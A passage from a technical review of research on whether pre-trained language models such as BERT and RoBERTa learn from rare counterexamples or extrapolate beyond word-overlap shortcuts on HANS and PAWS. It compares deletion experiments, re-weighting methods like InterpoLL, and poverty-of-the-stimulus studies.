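Multi-task learning helped both models on PAWS, but on HANS it helped only BERT, and that gain is less certain than it looks. Tu and colleagues mark it as significant at the 0.001 level, but they give two standard deviations for the same BERT-base score of 62.5% (3.4 in one table and 0.2 in another). With the larger figure, the gain would be significant only at about the 0.01 level. The gains on PAWS don't have this problem.

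They then asked whether the improvement on PAWS came from the auxiliary data or from better use of the minority examples in QQP. Leaving out HANS lowered BERT's PAWS score by only 0.6 points, while leaving out MNLI lowered it by 3.6, so training on counterexamples from the other task was not the main cause. They also deleted the full-overlap minority examples from either QQP or MNLI and compared the effect with that of deleting the same number of random pairs.

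| Pairs deleted in multi-task training | BERT-base on PAWS (Quora part) |
|---|---|
| None | 45.9 (2.1) |
| 228 random pairs from QQP | 44.3 (0.3) |
| 228 minority examples from QQP | 38.2 (0.7) |
| 727 random pairs from MNLI | 45.0 (1.5) |
| 727 minority examples from MNLI | 44.3 (2.0) |

Deleting 228 minority examples from QQP, about 0.06% of the dataset, removed most of the benefit of multi-task learning. The score fell to 38.2%, two points above BERT's score with QQP alone. This deletion is in one respect cleaner than the one from MNLI, because it removed only pairs with complete overlap and Tu and colleagues report the exact result.

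All five scores, however, are below 50% and far below the 71.8% that a model would get by always answering "not a paraphrase". If BERT accepted all of the roughly 191 true paraphrases in the test, it rejected about 120 of the 486 false ones before the deletion and about 68 afterwards. In both cases it was following the shortcut on most of the pairs where the shortcut fails. The deletion made an already poor result worse, rather than causing a successful model to fail.

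The small effect of deleting minority examples from MNLI is also hard to interpret, because HANS was still among the auxiliary datasets. HANS contains 15,000 full-overlap non-entailments, about twenty times as many as were deleted from MNLI. Tu and colleagues do not report a run that leaves out both sources, so this result doesn't show whether counterexamples from one task help with the other.

The QQP deletion tests multi-task learning more than pre-training, because BERT's pre-training had not improved its performance on PAWS. Reif and Schwartz provide a comparison without multi-task learning. Deleting their broader set of minority examples, 18% of QQP, lowered RoBERTa-large's accuracy on PAWS from 51.5% to 44.5%, while deleting the same number of random examples lowered it to 49.6%. On non-paraphrases alone, accuracy fell from 17.7% to 4.9% after the minority examples were deleted and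 to 13.4% after random deletion.

Reif and Schwartz's averages are consistent with a test set in which about 44% of pairs are paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues report that share for the Wikipedia part of PAWS, so Reif and Schwartz probably used that part, and their overall scores are not comparable with those in the table above. The effect is in the same direction, but the starting point was again low.

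### The argument in four premises

Tu and colleagues conclude from these experiments that pre-training does not enable extrapolation. Their argument has four premises, the last of them unstated.

1. Pre-trained models do better on challenge sets than models trained from scratch.
2. The fine-tuning data contain a few minority examples of the same kind as the hard examples in the challenge sets.
3. Deleting those examples removes the advantage, while deleting equally many random examples does not.
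4. A model that could extrapolate to these patterns would keep its advantage after the deletion.

Conclusion: pre-training helps models learn from minority examples, and it does not let them extrapolate to unseen patterns.

Pre-trained models do better on HANS, and the gap is too large to be an accident of five runs. They don't do better on PAWS, so the general statement in premise 1 is true of only one of the two challenge sets. Tu and colleagues acknowledge the difference and explain that some patterns take more examples to learn. That explanation is compatible with their conclusion, but the PAWS result can't be evidence of how pre-training improves scores, because pre-training didn't improve the score on PAWS.

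The minority examples only partly match those in HANS, because 85% of the 727 pairs belong to one of its three parts, lexical overlap. Tu and colleagues argue that this is why the gains are largest there.

| Part of HANS | BERT-base | BERT-base, multi-task | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-base, multi-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 75.8 | 89.5 | 88.5 | 90.3 |
| Constituent | 59.1 | 61.9 | 70.0 | 64.8 |
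| Subsequence | 52.7 | 53.1 | 63.9 | 63.5 |

Multi-task learning raised BERT's accuracy by 13.7 points on lexical overlap, 2.8 on constituents and 0.4 on subsequences. This matches the paper's description and is good evidence that the method works through minority examples, since it helped where there were many and did almost nothing where there were few.

The step from BERT to RoBERTa looks different, with nearly even gains of 12.7 points on lexical overlap, 10.9 on constituents and 11.2 on subsequences. RoBERTa still removed a larger share of BERT's errors on lexical overlap, about half, compared with about a quarter in each of the other two parts. But the gain on subsequences needs explaining, because only about 109 of the 727 pairs fall outside lexical overlap, and by McCoy and colleagues' stricter count just 14 pairs in MNLI correspond to the subsequence part.

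RoBERTa may be able to learn a pattern from a dozen or so examples. Or it may learn from the more common counterexamples that overlap is an unreliable guide, and then apply its knowledge of grammar to patterns it has barely seen. The second would be a kind of extrapolation, though it depends on having some counterexamples, and BERT's success on some of the templates that McCoy and colleagues held back was similar. More pre-training would then help with both extrapolation and learning from rare examples, which Tu and colleagues treat as alternatives.

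On HANS, the deletion removes the advantage for most of the models, and the random deletions show that the smaller training set was not the cause. It is less certain which of the deleted pairs mattered, because the decisive drop comes after the deletion of 25,000 pairs, most of which don't share all their words. If accuracy had already collapsed with 1,570 pairs gone, the full-overlap examples would be the likely cause. If it was still well above 50%, the models must have been relying on something else, perhaps the pairs with slightly lower overlap.

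RoBERTa-large slightly resisted the effect of the deletion, which also limits the claim. It was the largest model and was pre-trained on the most text, so its remaining advantage could be an early sign of extrapolation that grows with scale. It could also come from counterexamples that the deletion missed. Reif and Schwartz's larger deletion supports the second explanation, since the same kind of model then got almost none of the HANS non-entailments right. But their deletion also made the shortcut more reliable in the remaining data, which might have overridden a modest ability to extrapolate.

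The evidence is narrow for a general conclusion about unseen patterns. Tu and colleagues tested two English-language tasks and two shortcuts, both versions of word overlap. They used two closely related model families and did the QQP deletion experiment only with BERT-base. They warn that partly hand-made challenge sets often cover one specific kind of change, and that results on them may not carry over to others.

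The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that a model that can extrapolate would keep its advantage after the deletion. The shortcut now gives the right answer on every remaining full-overlap training pair, and so does working out whether the hypothesis really follows from the premise. The two rules give different answers in the example of the doctors and the lawyer, but no remaining training pair of that kind shows which is right.

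When BERT is fine-tuned, its new output layer starts from random weights, so only the labelled pairs indicate what the three labels mean. This is much like a person learning from examples to sort sentence pairs into boxes marked A, B and C, without knowing what the letters stand for. If every example with complete overlap went into box A, the person might put the two sentences about the doctors and the lawyer there too, even while understanding that they differ in meaning.

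A low score on HANS after the deletion may therefore reflect the network's inductive bias (its preference among rules that fit the training data equally well) rather than a lack of ability. McCoy and colleagues had already attributed BERT's earlier failures mostly to MNLI, and the deletion makes MNLI even less informative about which rule is correct.

This objection has limits, because the rules don't explain the whole dataset equally well. The shortcut covers only pairs with high overlap, so a network that uses it needs other rules for the rest of MNLI, while a rule based on meaning would cover everything. A learner with a strong preference for one general rule could therefore choose the meaning-based rule even without counterexamples. Reif and Schwartz defend their own experiment in a similar way, arguing that examples a shortcut can solve may still contain information about other features,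 which models could learn to use more fully.

BERT's failure is thus evidence that pre-training did not give it a strong enough preference for the rule based on meaning, at least with ordinary fine-tuning. This matters in practice because users care more about what a network does than about what it could have done. But the failure does not show that BERT cannot extrapolate. Tu and colleagues come close to accepting this when they suggest that extrapolation may require "additional inductive bias" or new learning algorithms. Experiments with deliberately ambiguous training data can test the preference more directly.

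Because the only high-overlap pairs left are entailments, training also encourages the network to use the shortcut on the kind of sentence pair that HANS contains. A better test of extrapolation would delete the high-overlap entailments too, so that the network would have to apply whatever it had learned from other pairs. Tu and colleagues did not report such a run.

A similar experiment that He describes works in the opposite direction. Researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-large only on high-overlap MNLI pairs, chosen so that the labels were equally common and overlap gave no clue to the answer. They then tested it on low-overlap pairs. Although the training data no longer contained the shortcut, the change in overlap still affected accuracy, which He attributes to low-overlap pairs depending on features that are new or rare in the training data.

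## What it takes to learn from rare counterexamples

If pre-trained models do well on HANS because they learn from a few hundred minority examples, their scores should rise when those examples are easier to learn from. That should happen when the pattern is simple, fine-tuning lasts long enough, the model is larger, or training gives the minority examples more weight. Experiments support all four predictions, although several of the gains look smaller when the two labels are scored separately.

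### Easy and hard patterns

To test their explanation that the PAWS pattern is harder to learn than the HANS one, Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on each challenge set. They used 11,990 training pairs from the Quora part of PAWS and the same number drawn at random from the 30,000 HANS pairs, keeping the remaining HANS pairs for evaluation. Every model quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS, but accuracy on PAWS rose slowly, and the models had difficulty reaching about 90% even with the full training set. Always answering "not a paraphrase" already scores 71.8% on the usual PAWS test.

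PAWS sentences are longer and more complicated than HANS sentences. The longer sentence in each pair averages 20.7 words in PAWS and 9.2 in HANS, and the taller parse tree (a diagram of how phrases sit inside larger phrases) averages 11.4 levels in PAWS and 7.5 in HANS. BERT-base and RoBERTa-base both did worse on PAWS as length and height increased. One of the harder pairs is "What's classy if you're poor, but trashy if you're rich?" and the same question with "poor" and "rich" swapped. A model has to track which adjective goes with which condition, while in most HANS pairs it only has to find the subject and object of a short sentence.

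The perfect scores on HANS are less informative than they look, because the training and test pairs came from the same thirty templates, and a model can reach 100% by learning just those templates. When McCoy and colleagues left some templates out of training, BERT failed completely on some of them. MNLI's minority examples are natural sentences, so a model can't learn from them by this shortcut. The experiment therefore probably exaggerates how much easier the HANS pattern is for a model trained on MNLI.

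The PAWS pattern is also rarer. By Tu and colleagues' counts, minority examples make up about 0.07% of QQP and 0.18% of MNLI. Adding PAWS pairs to QQP a few hundred at a time would help separate the effects of rarity and difficulty, but Tu and colleagues did not report this experiment.

Mislabelled pairs may make rare counterexamples harder to learn from. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues point out that some of QQP's labels are wrong. If an annotator marks "Bangkok vs Shanghai?" and "Shanghai vs Bangkok?" as different in meaning, the pair counts as a minority example, but the model is trained on a wrong label. A few dozen such errors would have little effect in QQP as a whole but could have a large effect among its 247 or so minority examples.

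### Longer fine-tuning

Tu and colleagues tracked BERT-base after every epoch. Its in-distribution accuracy on MNLI and QQP levelled off around the third epoch, while its accuracy on HANS and PAWS kept rising until about the tenth. They reported an improvement of more than 30%, which must be relative, since BERT-base ended at only 36.1% on PAWS.

The same delay appeared within MNLI. Minority examples here included all non-entailments with at least 80% overlap. The model's error on those in the training set took more than 15 epochs to get close to zero, much longer than its average error. On held-out MNLI pairs, accuracy on minority examples levelled off around epoch 10, compared with epoch 5 for all pairs.

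The delay is expected, because each update reduces the error on a small batch of examples, 32 for BERT-base. Only about one batch in 17 contains a full-overlap non-entailment, so most early updates either reinforce the shortcut or don't affect it. Once the model classifies the ordinary pairs correctly, they produce little error, and the remaining mistakes have more influence on each update.

Researchers usually use in-distribution accuracy to decide when to stop fine-tuning or which saved version of a model to keep. The minority examples barely affect that score. MNLI's development set, which researchers use for this purpose, has 9,815 pairs, and about 18 of them are full-overlap non-entailments if these are as common there as in the training set. Getting all 18 right instead of all 18 wrong would raise the score by less than 0.2 points, about as much as it varies between runs of the same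 model. A researcher who stops after three epochs therefore couldn't tell from the score if the model still got these examples wrong.

Tu and colleagues conclude that choosing a robust model requires a criterion other than the usual one. They used the usual one themselves, so some of their runs may have scored higher on HANS at other epochs. Choosing the version with the best HANS score would be a poor solution because it would use the challenge set's counterexamples to select the model. Held-out minority examples from MNLI would avoid this problem, but 18 full-overlap pairs are too few for a reliable choice.

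BERT's training error fell to zero, and its accuracy on held-out minority examples rose and then stayed level. Just memorizing the minority examples in the training data would not have improved accuracy on new ones, so the model was learning something more general from them. Tu and colleagues leave open why pre-trained models do not overfit to so few examples.

### Larger pre-trained models

Bandel and colleagues studied model size and training length together. They fine-tuned each model six times, with different random seeds and learning rates, and reported the median result after one epoch and after six. For natural language inference, they used only the lexical overlap part of HANS. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last column averages the scores for the two labels, so it only approximates the median overall score.

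| Model | Epochs | Entailment pairs | Non-entailment pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 50.5 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 52.8 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 59.4 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 75.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 99.4 | 9.7 | 54.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 87.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 90.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 96.0 |

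RoBERTa-large nearly solves this part of HANS without any HANS-style training pairs. Its score is already high after one epoch, when it had trained on each minority example only once. BERT-large and RoBERTa-base also improve a lot with more training.

BERT-base, by contrast, gains accuracy on non-entailments (from 3.6% to 43.5%) but loses it on entailments (from 97.3% to 62.0%), so its average hardly changes. It no longer answers "entailment" for almost every pair, but it is still poor at telling the two kinds of pair apart.

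Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on the shortcut by the gap in accuracy between the two labels, which for BERT-base shrinks from 93.7 points to 18.5. The gap is only informative alongside overall accuracy, because a model that guessed at random would have a gap of zero. Among the smaller versions of BERT, for example, an 11-million-parameter model has a smaller gap after six epochs (28.4 points) than a 41-million-parameter one (37.1), yet both average about 50% accuracy.

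Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base for up to 20 epochs and got 75.8% on the same part of HANS. Longer training may explain the difference, but BERT-base's HANS scores also vary widely between random seeds.

The gains are much smaller on PAWS. The next table gives accuracy on the non-paraphrases, where the shortcut fails. ELECTRA is another model, pre-trained to spot words that a second network had replaced.

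| Model | After one epoch | After six epochs |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 9.3 | 21.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 19.0 | 23.9 |
| ELECTRA-base | 17.5 | 35.1 |
| ELECTRA-large | 23.9 | 42.0 |

ELECTRA-large has the best overall score, 56.6%, but a model that rejected every pair would get 71.8%. RoBERTa-large gets 92.4% of the HANS non-entailments right but only 23.9% of the PAWS non-paraphrases, so a model can nearly stop using a shortcut on one task while still using it on another.

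Bandel and colleagues also built a reading comprehension test in which a model has to decide whether a passage answers a question. Annotators rewrote 365 questions to share most of their words with the passage, which makes even the unanswerable ones look answerable. After six epochs, the small, base and large versions of ELECTRA correctly rejected 32.6%, 54.6% and 72.3% of the unanswerable questions, so size mattered a great deal on this task. Training beyond the first epoch raised each score by only about one percentage point.

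They present their findings as a disagreement with Tu and colleagues, whom they read as finding only a marginal effect of size and training length. But Tu and colleagues called the effect of model size and pre-training data marginal only for PAWS, and reported further gains of 5 to 10 points on HANS. The two studies largely agree about RoBERTa on PAWS, where the large version beats the base version by only two points on the non-paraphrases after six epochs.

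Larger models do better. They might make better use of the minority examples because they have more weights to adjust during fine-tuning, or because they learned more during pre-training. Bandel and colleagues favour the second explanation and support it with a test that involves no fine-tuning. They took 3,000 sentences from Wikipedia articles too new to be in the models' training text. They ranked the sentences by the probability that three sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, assigned to them, then compared the top and bottom fifths.

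They measured the models' perplexity on each group (lower is better). Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among when it predicts a blanked-out word.

| Model | Probable sentences | Improbable sentences |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.5 | 11.2 |
| BERT-large | 2.4 | 9.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | 2.4 | 14.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 2.2 | 9.4 |

The large models have 4–8% lower perplexity than the base models on the probable sentences and 15–33% lower perplexity on the improbable ones. Bandel and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at learning from rare kinds of text in general, and that this ability carries over to rare kinds of fine-tuning examples.

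This evidence is fairly weak. Perplexity cannot go below 1, so a model already at 2.5 has little room to improve. Pre-training minimizes the logarithm of perplexity, and on that scale the gains are closer together, roughly 4% and 7% for BERT and 10% and 15% for RoBERTa. The contrast also depends on which model sizes one compares. Between the two smallest versions of BERT, perplexity falls by about the same proportion on both groups of sentences.

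Improbable sentences also have no direct link to minority examples. "The lawyer visited the doctors" is an ordinary sentence, but its combination with a particular premise and label is rare in MNLI. Bandel and colleagues describe their explanation as speculation. Training a BERT-large from scratch would have tested the explanation better. If that model did no better on HANS than BERT-base trained from scratch, extra capacity during fine-tuning could not be the whole explanation.

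A size effect fits both accounts of what pre-training does, because Bandel and colleagues left the minority examples in the training data. RoBERTa-large could have learned from those examples or worked out the pattern largely without them. Reif and Schwartz deleted such examples, and their results suggest that the model needed counterexamples of some kind.

### More weight for minority examples

Ordinary fine-tuning counts every example equally, so rare ones have little influence. Several methods give them more.

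Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues fine-tune a model on the full training set, then again on only the "forgettable" examples, which a weaker network failed to learn or retain. Group-robust training minimizes the error on the group of examples the model handles worst. Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, notes that this method needs a group label for every training example and can overfit small groups. *Just Train Twice* (2021) avoids labelling the whole training set by training one model, then training a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong.

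The forgettable examples raised BERT-base's HANS score from 62.9% to 70.5%, while its MNLI accuracy fell from 84.4% to 83.1%. The weaker network, which ignores word order, produced 63,390 such examples. A second round of training on the same number of random examples gave only 63.6% on HANS, so the choice of examples mattered, not just the extra training. On PAWS, BERT-base rose from 34.5% to 48.8%, and XLNet-large, another pre-trained model, rose from 48.4% to 65.2%.

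The weak network's forgettable examples improved BERT more than BERT's own did. BERT's own 17,748 forgettable examples brought it to 68.9% on HANS. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues found that an equally small sample of the weak network's examples still worked better, so the difference wasn't just due to the number of examples. A network that can't use word order has to rely on shortcuts, so its mistakes are more likely to be minority examples. Among its forgettable MNLI examples, word overlap was slightly higher in non-entailments than in entailments, the reverse of the usual imbalance.

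BERT seems to need ordinary examples to learn the task before it can benefit much from minority examples. When Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues skipped the first round and trained BERT only on the weak network's forgettable examples, it scored 68.2% on MNLI and 55.4% on HANS. Training it on the same number of random examples gave 79.9% and 51.8%.

### Mixing minority examples into the rest

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) takes a different approach, called InterpoLL. It changes how the model represents the majority examples, which are the ones that fit the shortcut.

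1. Train a small network on the task. Treat the training examples it gets wrong as minority examples and the ones it gets right as majority examples.
2. For each majority example in a batch, pick a random minority example with the same label.
3. Pass both through the main model to get a vector for each, f(x_maj) and f(x_min).
4. Draw a random number λ between 0 and 0.5 and mix the two vectors:

z = (1 − λ) f(x_maj) + λ f(x_min)

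5. Predict the label from z, and use the error to update all the model's weights. Leave the vectors of minority examples unmixed.

Suppose the majority example is an entailment with full word overlap. It is then mixed with an entailment that the small network got wrong, perhaps because its hypothesis shares few words with its premise. The mixed vector still belongs to an entailment but has a weaker signal of high overlap, so overlap becomes a less reliable clue. Since λ averages 0.25, about three-quarters of the mixture comes from the majority example. Allowing λ to go up to 1 made results much worse, as did several other ways of choosing it.

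Korakakis and colleagues tested InterpoLL on models ranging from BERT-base to T5-3B, a Google model with about three billion parameters. The table compares InterpoLL with ordinary fine-tuning.

| Model | HANS, ordinary | HANS, InterpoLL | PAWS, ordinary | PAWS, InterpoLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 62.4 | 75.6 | 33.8 | 56.9 |
| BERT-large | 73.8 | 78.2 | 42.9 | 59.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 74.7 | 80.1 | 45.4 | 60.5 |
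| XLNet-large | 75.3 | 81.6 | 47.6 | 59.7 |
| ELECTRA-large | 76.2 | 81.8 | 49.3 | 61.6 |
| T5-large | 77.8 | 82.9 | 50.1 | 63.9 |
| T5-3B | 78.9 | 84.5 | 51.2 | 65.1 |
| GPT-2 medium | 61.2 | 67.8 | 44.9 | 54.3 |
| GPT-2 large | 70.8 | 77.4 | 47.5 | 59.6 |

With InterpoLL, BERT-base does slightly better on HANS than an ordinary RoBERTa-large with three times as many parameters. InterpoLL lowers BERT-base's MNLI accuracy by only 0.3 points. BERT-base scored 72.5% on HANS and 52.9% on PAWS with group-robust training, and almost the same with just-train-twice, so InterpoLL is a clear but moderate improvement on older methods. InterpoLL's gains persist in larger models. Size alone helped less in this comparison. Under ordinary fine-tuning, T5-3B scores only about four points higher on HANS than RoBERTa-large, though it has about eight times as many parameters.

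The PAWS results are harder to judge. BERT-base's ordinary score of 33.8% suggests that Korakakis and colleagues used the Quora part. If so, even T5-3B with InterpoLL scores below the 71.8% a model would get by answering "not a paraphrase" for every pair. A model could also gain many points just by giving that answer more often, and Korakakis and colleagues do not report separate scores for the two labels. The gains on HANS are more convincing because HANS has balanced labels.

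InterpoLL does not seem to remove the word-overlap shortcut from the model. Korakakis and colleagues measured how easily a simple classifier could read word overlap from the model's vectors, judging this by how much the vectors shortened a description of that feature. The description was 2.9 times shorter after ordinary fine-tuning, 2.7 times after InterpoLL and 3.9 times after just-train-twice. The difference between the first two is within the variation between runs. After InterpoLL, the model still represents overlap about as clearly as after ordinary fine-tuning, but presumably relies on it less when choosing a label.

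Any method that picks out the examples a weak network gets wrong will also pick out mislabelled ones. To test this, Korakakis and colleagues added errors to 5% of the training labels. BERT-base's accuracy on MNLI fell to 41.8% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 64.8% with InterpoLL. The 43-point drop under ordinary fine-tuning is surprisingly large for so few wrong labels, and they don't explain it. Until someone repeats the experiment, the result is weak evidence that InterpoLL can cope with label noise.

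### Where the gains occur

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) break down HANS in more detail in *UNMASK*. They used a language model to propose possible shortcuts as short programs, such as one that checks whether two sentences share more than half their words. They kept the patterns that correlated with a label, then edited sentences to remove each pattern and measured whether the classifier's answer changed. Of ten patterns they selected in MNLI, BERT-base relied on nine and RoBERTa-base on six, including all three that involved word overlap. They then used these patterns to test several methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts.

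The method that did best overall on HANS trains a simple second model that sees only the shortcut patterns. Examples that this second model can solve count less in the main model's training, and rare combinations of pattern and label count more. The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning and just-train-twice. The first three columns give accuracy on non-entailments. The last column is calculated from the overall scores, assuming the two halves of HANS count equally.

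| Model and method | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | All entailments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, ordinary | 9.5 | 1.4 | 5.3 | 99 |
| BERT-base, shortcut model and weights | 55.5 | 19.3 | 34.7 | 93 |
| BERT-base, just-train-twice | 34.2 | 25.5 | 34.0 | 85 |
| RoBERTa-base, ordinary | 80.5 | 30.2 | 40.7 | 98 |
| RoBERTa-base, shortcut model and weights | 90.2 | 39.8 | 55.2 | 95 |
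| RoBERTa-base, just-train-twice | 74.3 | 37.3 | 40.2 | 94 |

The best method removed about half of BERT's errors on lexical overlap, 31% on constituents and 18% on subsequences. For RoBERTa the shares were about 50%, 24% and 14%. These shares fall in the same order as the number of minority examples in MNLI for each category, which McCoy and colleagues counted as 189, 58 and 14. This is good evidence that the method works by making better use of examples already in MNLI.

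Some of the improvement on non-entailments comes with lower accuracy on entailments. Ravuru and Srivastava state that entailment accuracy stayed above 97% for every method except one that isn't in the table, but their overall scores imply an entailment accuracy of only about 85% for BERT-base with just-train-twice. For RoBERTa-base, just-train-twice lowered the overall HANS score from 74.5% to 72.5%, so giving more weight to a model's mistakes does not always help.

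The gains for BERT also depend on a weak baseline. The best method raised BERT's overall HANS score from 52.4% to 65.0%, but Tu and colleagues got 62.5% with ordinary fine-tuning. Ravuru and Srivastava trained for at most five epochs in batches of 1,024, or about 1,900 updates. They also set the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to rise gradually over the first 2,000 updates, so it never reached its full value. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base for up to about 245,000 updates. Training for longer may therefore produce much of the 12.6-point gain. For this reason, Bandel and colleagues recommend comparing such methods with large, fully trained models.

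### Re-weighting and extrapolation

All these methods depend on counterexamples in the training data. Giving an example more weight does not add new sentences, so a model still has only 14 subsequence pairs to learn from, however often it sees them. The gains show that ordinary fine-tuning uses the available counterexamples poorly, which fits Tu and colleagues' claim that challenge accuracy depends on learning from them. Because all the methods used counterexamples, the gains cannot show whether a model could have succeeded without any.

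Part of the gain may not require new learning. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues looked at the probability of entailment that BERT-base assigned to each HANS pair after ordinary fine-tuning. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, BERT labelled nearly every pair "entailment", but a much higher cut-off separated many of the entailments from the non-entailments. After the second round of fine-tuning, on forgettable examples, the best cut-off was 0.5. The second round therefore partly corrected BERT's bias toward "entailment". BERT had already learned some of the difference between the two kinds of pair, either in pre-training or from the minority examples in the first round.

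The gains were also narrow. The same BERT model did no better on three other inference tests, including one that removes pairs a model can solve from the hypothesis alone. When Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues chose the forgettable examples with a network given only the hypotheses, the score on that test rose from 76.5% to 78.0%. This suggests that a model learns to avoid the shortcut its extra examples contradict, rather than learning a more general rule based on meaning. InterpoLL's gains were somewhat broader, raising BERT-base's average score from 69.3% to 72.4% on a collection of tests from other datasets.

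One of Korakakis and colleagues' experiments comes closer to testing extrapolation. They deleted the MNLI entailments with high word overlap and the contradictions that had a negation in the hypothesis. This is roughly the reverse of what Tu and colleagues did, which was to delete the non-entailments with full overlap. The remaining high-overlap pairs were all non-entailments, so the training data now supported the opposite shortcut, that high overlap means "not entailed". The entailments in HANS contradict this shortcut.

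After this deletion, BERT-base scored 54.3% on HANS with ordinary fine-tuning and 71.9% with InterpoLL. To reach 71.9%, the InterpoLL model must have got at least 44% of the entailments right, even if it got every non-entailment right. The same calculation gives a minimum of only 9% for ordinary fine-tuning. The InterpoLL model apparently extrapolated, by Tu and colleagues' definition, to a group of examples missing from its fine-tuning data.

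The result is only suggestive. Korakakis and colleagues do not say how much overlap counted as high, so entailments with fairly high overlap may have remained. They also do not report separate scores for the two labels or how much the results varied between runs. But if the result holds up, the same pre-trained network can fail on a missing pattern with one method of fine-tuning and partly succeed with another. Failure after ordinary fine-tuning would therefore not show that pre-training cannot support extrapolation.

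## Choosing the right rule without counterexamples

When Tu and colleagues removed the counterexamples from MNLI, the remaining full-overlap pairs fitted both the shortcut and the intended rule, and most pre-trained networks lost their advantage on HANS. Other researchers have deliberately created the same ambiguity in much simpler tasks. In some of these tasks, a pre-trained network follows the intended rule even though its fine-tuning data contain no counterexamples.

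### Training data that fit two rules

Linguists call this kind of experiment the poverty-of-the-stimulus design. The name comes from Noam Chomsky's argument that children hear too few revealing sentences to learn some rules of grammar from experience alone, and so must be born with a preference for rules based on sentence structure. To find out which of two rules a network prefers, researchers fine-tune it only on examples where both rules give the same label, then test it on examples where the labels differ.

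*Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?* (Warstadt and Bowman, 2020) applied this design to BERT-large. In one task, BERT learned to tell acceptable questions from unacceptable ones, using pairs such as "Has the man who is going seen the cat?" and "Is the man who going has seen the cat?" Both are formed from the statement "The man who is going has seen the cat". The correct rule moves the auxiliary verb of the main clause ("has") to the front. A cruder rule moves the last auxiliary, which is also "has" here. The test questions are formed from statements such as "The man has seen the cat who is going", where the last auxiliary is "is". A model using the cruder rule would therefore accept "Is the man has seen the cat who going?"

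Warstadt and Bowman fine-tuned BERT 20 times on each of four tasks, with 10,000 training sentences per task. They counted a test pair as correct only if BERT labelled both sentences correctly, so guessing would score 25%.

| Task | Test pairs correct over 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Acceptable questions | above 99% in every run |
| Reflexive pronouns such as "himself" | median above 92%, but about half in some runs |
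| Tense of the verb in a subordinate clause | median above 99%, with two runs between 75% and 90% |
| "Any" and negation | median about 0%, best run 32% |

The tense task is the most informative because BERT had no reason to learn its classification during pre-training. In the question task, BERT probably already knew which questions are normal English and may simply have attached the labels to that knowledge. In the tense task, every sentence is grammatical, and the label depends on whether the verb in the subordinate clause is in the past tense. That verb comes first in every training sentence ("The critic who sang arias praised a lady") and second in every test sentence ("The critic praised a lady who sang arias"). BERT nearly always classified the test sentences by the verb in the subordinate clause rather than the verb that came first.

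BERT did not consistently follow the crude rule that Warstadt and Bowman expected on "any" either. Six of the 20 runs instead grouped the sentences with "any" near the end. People also tend to misjudge some of these test sentences, so this may be a poor test of a preference for structure.

A high score shows that BERT's answers match the intended rule, but another rule that nobody thought of could produce the same answers. Warstadt and Bowman estimate that an unrelated rule with a one-in-four chance of matching on each task would match on at least three of the four about 5% of the time. They also did not run the same tasks on a network without pre-training, so the experiment alone doesn't show that the preference came from pre-training.

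### More pre-training text, fewer counterexamples

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested the role of pre-training by varying the amount of text. They combined four linguistic features with five surface features to make 20 ambiguous tasks. The linguistic features are a main verb ending in "-ing", an adjective, an irregular past-tense verb, and a construction that distinguishes "Sue is eager to sleep" from "Sue is likely to sleep". The surface features are the sentence's length, whether it begins with "the", whether it contains "the", whether "the" comes before "a", and whether it is in title case.

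The sentences below come from the task that pairs an "-ing" main verb with the word "the". The correct label always follows the verb.

| Use | "-ing" main verb | Contains "the" | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Yes | Yes | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. |
| Training | No | No | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. |
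| Counterexample | Yes | No | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed some vase. |
| Counterexample | No | Yes | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying the vase. |
| Test | Yes | No | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. |
| Test | No | Yes | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. |

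Every sentence here has exactly one verb in "-ing", so a network can't succeed by looking for the ending and has to find the main verb. In the training sentences shown, the main verb comes first, but in the test sentences it comes after another clause, so the rule "the first verb ends in -ing" would fail too.

Warstadt and colleagues pre-trained 12 RoBERTa models, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the public RoBERTa-base, whose training text they estimate at 30 billion words. For each task, they replaced 0%, 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training examples with counterexamples. With three learning rates and nine control tasks, they did 3,471 fine-tuning runs in total.

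They scored each run by the correlation between the network's answers and the correct labels on the test sentences. A score of 1 means the network always followed the linguistic rule, −1 means it always followed the surface rule, and 0 means it favoured neither. If answers and labels are both evenly split, a score of 0.5 means 75% of the answers followed the linguistic rule.

The control tasks tested each feature without a competing one. Most models did almost perfectly. Only models pre-trained on less than 100 million words had trouble, and only with the adjective and "eager or likely" features. Warstadt and colleagues left out runs where the network had failed the relevant control, so if a network in the remaining runs preferred the surface feature, it wasn't because it couldn't detect the linguistic one.

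The table shows how many counterexamples it took for the linguistic rule to start winning, over all the tasks together.

| Words of pre-training text | Share of counterexamples needed | Number per 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | never fully switched, even at 1% | more than 100, if any number is enough |
| 10 million and 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% | 30 to 100 |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% | 10 to 30 |
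| about 30 billion | already switching at 0% | often none |

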